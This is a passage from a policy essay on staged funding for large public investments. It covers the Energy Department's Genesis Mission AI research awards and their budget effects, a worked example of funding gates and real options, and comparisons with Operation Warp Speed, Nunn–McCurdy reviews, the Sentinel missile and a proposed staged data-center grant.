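The research awards come in two sizes, according to *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, an article from Granted AI, a company that caters to grant applicants. A Phase I project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a Phase II project gets $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase I team is supposed to develop a way of doing research with AI and demonstrate that it works. To move to Phase II, the team has to persuade the department that a version costing at least eight times as much is worth funding.

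The department's announcements describe the standard only loosely. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) named 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and quoted Gil as saying that the teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" when scientists combine AI with their own expertise, data and computing. NASA's cargo companies, by contrast, knew in advance what they had to demonstrate to receive each payment.

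The dates also show that teams did not have to complete Phase I to win the biggest awards so far. A nine-month project chosen in late July 2026 would run until at least late April 2027, but the department announced the 12 larger awards after only 11 weeks. Those teams presumably qualified through earlier work. The July list already included a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy.

The department may do so in 2027 because it will not have enough money for everyone. If 250 teams finish Phase I and all apply for the October average of about $13 million, they would need about $3.3 billion, or $1.1 billion a year. The department will have to turn most of them down, and ending a project after nine months and $750,000 wastes very little. But a tight budget does not guarantee that the department will choose by results, and without a published test, rejected teams and Congress will find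 it hard to tell whether it did.

### Whose money is it?

Most of the mission's early money came from existing funding. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traces it mainly to the department's regular appropriations, including projects its Office of Science was already funding, with some from the 2025 tax and spending law. Lockwood, who writes about scientific computing, understood that the department had taken the $293 million for the open competition from other offices' research budgets, relabeled it, and made those offices compete to get it back.

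Almeida (2026), also writing for Granted AI, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed 7 percent cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady, so by this account the department made the reduction itself. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

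The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as diversion. Together, the $320 million and $293 million equal about 7 percent of the Office of Science's yearly budget, but the loss to other research was smaller because some of the work already existed and some of the money came from elsewhere. Some of the money also went back to the same fields. The October awards include a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the theory of fundamental particles and another at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on particle accelerators. But physicists can now win that money only by proposing to use AI, so those whose experiments have no use for it have lost funding.

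The administration's 2027 budget supports the critics more clearly. It requested $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, but the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* put the increase for all the programs under Gil at $116 million, for a total of $8.38 billion. Nearly all of the office's money would therefore have been transferred from existing programs or freed by cutting them. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the White House expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027, so other agencies were unlikely to make up the difference.

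### Congress and the 2027 budget

Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, though neither opposed the mission. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy bill in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. The bill would provide $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, and increase support for AI, including Genesis, according to the committee's summary. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's cost and equipment needs, AGU (2026) reported.

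In November the Senate committee released a draft that would limit Genesis work in three of the department's offices to about $467.8 million. The administration's request also covered quantum research, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the draft would clearly fund a much smaller program than the administration wanted. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He said he had no higher priority than winning Congress over.

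By late November, Congress had not passed a 2027 appropriation for the mission. A stopgap law funded the department at its 2026 level until December 11, so lawmakers had less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break to agree on one.

### Has lock-in begun?

The Genesis Mission is not yet locked in. As with the data centers, the main argument for it has not weakened, so continuing it is not evidence of sunk-cost reasoning. The department can also still withdraw cheaply, because most of the awards are small and short, and in the July announcement it reserved the right to cancel a selection before issuing any money.

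Yearly appropriations have limited the mission's growth but did little to control its start. The department launched it by moving money within a budget that Congress had already approved for science in general. Members never had to vote for Genesis and could not easily oppose it without voting against the laboratories. The Senate's limit, if the final law keeps it, may matter more than the exact amount appropriated, because it would prevent the department from making up a shortfall by taking more from physics. A stopgap law is a weaker control because it lets existing work continue at last year's rate without anyone having to defend it.

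The Genesis Mission has a wide range of supporters, but some have conflicting interests. A university with a $600,000 Genesis project may have lost a larger grant in nuclear physics, so its president has reasons to lobby both for and against the mission. Clinch River's contractors had no such conflict. Support will probably strengthen as Phase II grows, because three-year awards pay for staff and students who would lose their jobs if the funding ended.

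Equipment could be harder to give up. Lockwood lists three supercomputers the department has brought under the Genesis name, one for Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two for Argonne. Two of them have about 10,000 AI chips each. If the mission ended, other scientists could use the machines, so their salvage value would be high for a few years. The greater risk is that their operating costs would take priority over research grants, as Squires's prototypes did over software.

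It may also be hard to tell when the mission has failed. DARPA promised a vehicle that would travel a set distance at a set speed, and anyone could see whether it did. No comparable test exists for doubling the productivity of science. Counts of papers or patents can rise without better discoveries, and a real improvement might have happened anyway as scientists adopted commercial AI. Congress could ask the department to choose a few measures now and record their current values, before the first Phase I projects finish in the spring of 2027 and their teams start asking for more funding.

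## Staged funding when time is short

Anyone who believes a race is close will object to the staged payments that the Genesis Mission is supposed to use, because each pause to check results helps the rival. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*, a summary of the 2026 defense act, similarly complains that a new weapon can take more than a decade to reach the troops, and that by then the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. But if threats change that much in ten years, a government that commits all the money in the first year will often buy the wrong thing. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely that mistake is and how much harm the delay would do.

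### The arithmetic of a gate

The project in the worked example costs 100 and is worth 150 if its rationale holds, or 40 if the rationale fails. If the rationale has a 70 percent chance of holding, an owner who commits the whole 100 now gets 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 40 = 117 on average, a gain of 17.

The owner could instead spend 20, find out whether the rationale holds, and spend the other 80 only if it does. The expected gain is then 0.7 × (150 − 80) − 20 = 29. The extra 12 comes entirely from the case where the rationale fails, because the committed owner then spends another 80 on something worth 40, while the staged owner stops.

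If waiting for the answer lowers the value of a successful project by *D*, staging is worth 29 − 0.7*D*. It beats committing everything as long as *D* is below about 17, or 11 percent of the project's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated a loss of 5.5 percent a year for a mid-sized data center. At that rate, *D* would grow by about 8 a year here, so staging could delay the project by roughly two years and still beat committing everything.

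That estimate covers only the owner's losses and leaves out the race. Suppose losing the race would cut the project's value from 150 to 40. Committing everything would then be the better plan only if the gate raised the chance of losing by more than about 16 percentage points. That is possible in a very close race, but an official who wants to skip a gate should be able to explain why a few months would matter so much.

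The answer also changes with the chance that the rationale holds.

| Chance that the rationale holds | Gain from committing now | Gain from staging, before any delay | Value lost to delay at which staging stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −27 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | −5 | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 17 | 29 | 17 |
| 90% | 39 | 43 | 4 |
| 95% | 44.5 | 46.5 | 2 |

In the first two rows, committing everything loses money, so the alternative to staging is not to start. In the other rows, the alternative is to commit everything. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the rationale can accept a delay of only about six months, so people who object to gates may be reasoning correctly from a confident forecast. But gates also make it possible to start projects that would otherwise be too risky, because a staged commitment needs only a 29 percent chance of success to break even, compared with 55 percent for a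 full one.

All of this assumes that spending 20 buys a correct answer. Suppose the test is wrong one time in five, whether or not the rationale holds. After a bad result, there would still be a 37 percent chance that the rationale holds, and the finished project would be worth 80.5 on average. Finishing costs 80, so the owner should go on whatever the result. A gate is useful only if its evidence could change the decision, so this test has no value even if it causes no delay.

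### Real options

Economists study this trade-off as a problem of real options. A financial option is a right to buy a share later at an agreed price, and a company that could build a plant next year has a similar option. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) explained that a company usually cannot undo an investment but can often postpone it until it knows more about prices and costs. A company that invests gives up the option to wait, and Pindyck argued elsewhere that the value of that option is part of the cost of the investment.

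In the example, committing everything costs 100 and brings in 117, but it also means giving up a staged plan worth 29. The full cost is therefore 129, which is 12 more than the investment brings in.

Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in their book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which stresses that waiting brings better information but never complete information, so an owner who waits for certainty will never invest. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the best rule as a trade-off between the size of the net benefit and how soon it arrives.

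Greater uncertainty usually makes the option to stop more valuable. If the project were worth either 162 or 12, its average value would still be 117, but the staged plan's expected gain would rise from 29 to 37 because stopping would avoid a larger loss. People who want to commit money to AI quickly often say that the technology could change everything and that nobody knows when. The uncertainty about timing is a reason to use gates, though the potential scale of the change may also make delay more harmful.

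### Paying to shorten the wait: Operation Warp Speed

A government that can't accept a long delay can pay for later work before the review that would normally approve it. The United States did this in May 2020 with Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defense and health departments to produce COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

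Companies still had to run clinical trials and get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, before anyone outside a trial could receive a vaccine. But they manufactured doses during the trials. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that five of the six chosen vaccines were in large-scale production by January 2021. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have lost money on the doses, but the public would not have received them.

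In the worked example, the owner might spend 20 on the test and another 20 on parts while waiting for the result. If the rationale fails, the owner still stops, because finishing would cost 60 and bring in 40. The expected gain is 0.7 × (150 − 60) − 40 = 23, which is 6 less than with ordinary staging. Buying the parts early is worthwhile if it avoids a delay that would reduce a successful project's value by more than about 9.

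The government also chose vaccines based on three different technologies, so that one scientific failure would not stop the whole effort. It initially agreed to buy 100 million doses from each company.

| Company | First production award | When the government paid | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Authorized in December 2020 |
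| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1.0 billion | At milestones | Authorized in February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Some trial results, no American application |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | American trial still running |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Final-stage trial not yet begun |

American regulators did not authorize Novavax's vaccine until July 2022 and never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. The first production awards for these three vaccines totaled $4.6 billion, over half of the total for all six, though the government may not have paid the full amount. That was a reasonable price for insurance, because officials could not know in 2020 which vaccines would work, and COVID-19 had killed more than 545,000 Americans by late March 2021.

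Manufacturing, as well as the trials, limited how quickly people could be vaccinated. By late March, companies had released 226 million doses of the three authorized vaccines, less than a third of what the government had ordered from them. A faster decision by the FDA would have helped some people sooner, but the factories would still have needed months to fill the orders.

Pfizer's contract protected the government best. The government paid nothing for development and owed nothing until it received authorized doses. If Pfizer had dropped the vaccine over safety or effectiveness, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. Pfizer could afford those terms, but Moderna needed money during development. Moderna charged only $12.25 a dose, but it also received a $3 bonus per dose for early authorization and $430 million for development and preparing its factories. Its first 100 million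 doses therefore cost the government at least $1.95 billion, at least as much as Pfizer's.

In return, the government learned more about Moderna. Officials could work inside the plants of the five companies whose development it funded and see production problems as they arose. Pfizer did not allow this. A government that pays only at the end takes less risk, but it may learn of problems later.

AI infrastructure lacks some of the conditions that made Warp Speed work. A vaccine trial gives a clear result, but no comparable test can show whether a country needs another data center. Backing several candidates is also harder because a one-gigawatt data-center campus costs about $41 billion, twice what the government had committed to all its vaccine work by March 2021.

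### A review that rarely ends a program

Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982, rising costs trigger a review of major weapons programs. The Pentagon must tell Congress when a weapon's cost per unit grows past set thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* describes two levels. A "significant" breach is a rise of 15 percent over the current estimate or 30 percent over the original one, and a "critical" breach is a rise of 25 percent over the current estimate or 50 percent over the original.

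At first the law required only a report. Senator John Tower compared that to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Since 2009, a critical breach has ended a program unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security, that nothing cheaper would do the job, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. A program that continues loses its most recent milestone approval and must be restructured before it can get a new one.

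The secretary nearly always certifies the program. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs between 1997 and 2009. The Pentagon declined to recertify only two programs. Adding the Congressional Research Service's figures for later years gives about 53 critical breaches up to 2015 and four programs that ended after a critical breach. The stricter rule of 2009 made little visible difference. There were about 33 critical breaches in the twelve years before it and about 20 in the seven years after, and two programs ended after a critical breach in each period.

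Breaches have since become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 12 critical and 12 significant breaches over the ten years beginning in 2012. The law may have encouraged better estimates, but the Pentagon also started fewer programs and canceled some troubled ones.

A low termination rate does not prove that the reviews are a sham, because many breaches come so late that finishing is sensible. According to the Congressional Research Service, 20 of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015 happened after production had begun. But a review held that late saves little money, since the decision is almost always to continue.

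The trigger also measures the wrong cost, because it spreads past spending over every unit. When the Air Force cut its planned order of a small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. Yet the official unit cost rose by 17 percent, enough for a significant breach, because the same development cost was spread over fewer bombs. Under the forward-looking rule, that development cost should not have counted. A better trigger would compare the remaining cost with the remaining benefit.

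### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile will replace the Minuteman III, a descendant of the missiles Kennedy and McNamara argued over. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). After a review, the Pentagon expected by July that even a modified program would cost $141 billion. The watchdog group POGO put that increase at 81 percent, which implies an original estimate of about $78 billion. The Pentagon certified the program and withdrew its milestone approval.

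Unlike many programs that reach this point, Sentinel had not begun production, so most of the $141 billion could still be saved. The main alternative was to keep repairing the Minuteman III, but the Air Force saw no workable way to do that in the long term. It may now have to keep the old missiles until 2050 anyway because Sentinel is late. Another alternative was to have fewer missiles, but Congress requires at least 400 on alert. A review of whether anything cheaper can meet a requirement is much less useful if the requirement itself needs reconsidering.

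The review did lead to changes. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in 2025 it decided that building 450 new ones would be more effective. In October 2026 it began another environmental study and disclosed that about 120 of them might go on land it does not own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). New silos may well be the better choice, but the Pentagon certified the program and its cost estimate before the Air Force had settled the most expensive part of the design.

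The Air Force wants a new milestone approval for its Sentinel missile by the end of 2026 and the first working missiles in the early 2030s, according to its *Delivering deterrence*. The cost estimate was due in the summer, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that the new figures were not ready. In February, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late, and described slow progress on software. The Air Force, which has since assembled an inert missile upright, expects flight tests to begin sooner, in 2027, according to Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

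The coming decision is a better opportunity than the one in 2024, because the Air Force now knows more about the silos. But it has kept developing the missile and has asked for $4.6 billion for 2027. If the Pentagon approves the program before publishing the new estimate, the second gate will have the same weakness as the first.

### A staged contract for a data center

Suppose the federal government gives $4 billion toward a one-gigawatt campus that costs $41 billion. It could pay as follows.

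| Stage | Cost of the stage | Federal payment | Condition for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | The site can draw its full power |
| Building | $11 billion | $1.0 billion | The cooling and electrical systems pass a test |
| Computers, in five batches | $28 billion | $2.8 billion, in five equal payments | Each batch runs reliably for three months |

The size of each payment determines how much influence the government keeps. In this plan, it still holds 70 percent of the grant when the building is finished, whereas NASA had only $15 million left to withhold when SpaceX first flew to the space station. The most important gate comes before the company buys the computers. It need not cause much delay, because the evidence can come in while builders finish the site. As in Warp Speed, the government could also pay early for transformers and other parts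 that take a long time to arrive and that another site could use.

Somebody has to judge whether the company has met each condition. The FDA could reject a vaccine even though other officials had already paid for the doses. Under Nunn–McCurdy, by contrast, the Secretary of Defense rules on the Pentagon's own weapons. The Pentagon has also weakened an independent source of evidence by cutting its weapons-testing office and ending the office's public reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department says this will save money. Independent engineers could test the campus equipment, and a body outside the funding agency could report on whether the country still needs it. An agency that holds shares in the tenant should not do either job.

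The contract should also settle what happens if nobody decides, because continuing by default helped keep Concorde going. The campus grant could lapse 60 days after each gate unless a named official approved the next payment and published the reasons. The Nunn–McCurdy record suggests that this rule will do little if approval is routine. A lapse can also end a good project by accident, for instance during a government shutdown, so the contract might allow one short extension.

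Exit payments are easier to agree on before either side wants to leave. The AstraZeneca contract tied them to the share of work completed, while Novavax and Sanofi would have had to negotiate theirs afterward. In the worked example, a fee of 10 for stopping at the gate would reduce the value of staging from 29 to 26. At a fee of 40, stopping would be no cheaper than finishing, so the gate would be useless. For the campus, the government could promise to cover canceled equipment orders up to a fixed limit, so that both sides would know what leaving would cost.

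Staging is also worth more when a failed project's assets can be reused. Five of the six vaccine companies agreed to license their methods so that another manufacturer could supply the government if they abandoned production or went bankrupt, but officials warned that moving the work could take too long to be worthwhile. A data center should be easier to hand over, and the grant could require the lease and power connection to pass to a new operator if the first one fails. If a failed project in the example could recover 10 this way, staging would be worth 3 more.

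Contracts omit the last term more often than the others. Nunn–McCurdy reviews depend on a weapon's cost, so the law would not have forced one for the Minuteman program when the missile gap disappeared. A contract justified by a race should require a review when the forecast used to justify it changes. Suppose the agency approves the campus because it expects AI to match the best human researchers by 2029 and expects a national shortage of computing power. It could write both forecasts into the contract and name an outside panel to update them. If the panel's median date moved beyond 2032, or the rent for comparable computers fell by half, the next batch would need a new decision.

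Forecasts are too unreliable to justify canceling a project automatically, and most of the recent ones have underestimated AI. The trigger should therefore be able to speed up funding as well as slow it. Stronger demand could bring the next payment forward, much as Moderna earned a bonus for early authorization. If AI became dangerous sooner than expected, the government could redirect the campus to running existing models before paying for more computers.

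A $4 billion grant gives the government limited power over a $41 billion project. If the campus is profitable without federal money, the company may finish it alone. That protects taxpayers, but a government that wants to slow AI for safety reasons would also need regulation.

### Gaming, certainty and waivers

Companies and agencies will try to meet the letter of a milestone at the expense of its purpose. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned helicopter purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical cost breach. The Pentagon used to avoid breaches by revising its estimates, until Congress made it measure costs against the original ones as well. That change revealed significant breaches in 11 programs that had reported none. Milestones can't eliminate this behavior, but some are harder to manipulate. A data-center company could meet a spending target by overpaying for old chips, so it is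 better to test how much computing the site can do.

The objection from investors is more serious, and real-options theory supports it. Pindyck observed that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so governments that want more of it should offer stability and credibility. If a company sees a 10 percent chance of losing the last $2.8 billion of the campus grant to politics, that part of the grant is worth $280 million less to it, and it will want more money or wait to invest.

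But investors can accept a condition if they know what it is and can influence whether they meet it. Pfizer spent its own money on a vaccine because it had a buyer at a firm price. Gates become a problem when the government ignores its own terms, as the Commerce Department did when it stopped paying a chip-packaging company that was completing its milestones. A staged contract should therefore bind the government to pay when a company passes a gate. The forecast trigger is harder for investors to accept, since no company controls the forecast. Fixed exit payments would limit their losses, and the government could promise to finish paying for any batch of computers already ordered.

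Waivers are the hardest problem, because the people who can write a gate into a contract can usually remove it. Commerce released Intel from its remaining milestones, and defense secretaries have certified most of the weapons they reviewed. Some waivers are justified, for example if a war makes delay much more harmful than anyone expected when they signed the contract. An agency that waives one gate should still keep the later ones and publish its reasons, so that it can't use a single emergency to justify ending all checks.

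Congress can offer stronger protection by providing the money in stages. An agency can rewrite its own milestones, but it cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. That was the advantage of funding the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in two steps. For the campus, Congress could provide the first $1.2 billion now and vote on the computers when the building is nearly ready. The company would have less certainty, and some members would trade their votes for favors. But Congress would decide before the most expensive purchase, and funding the computers despite missed milestones would require a public vote.
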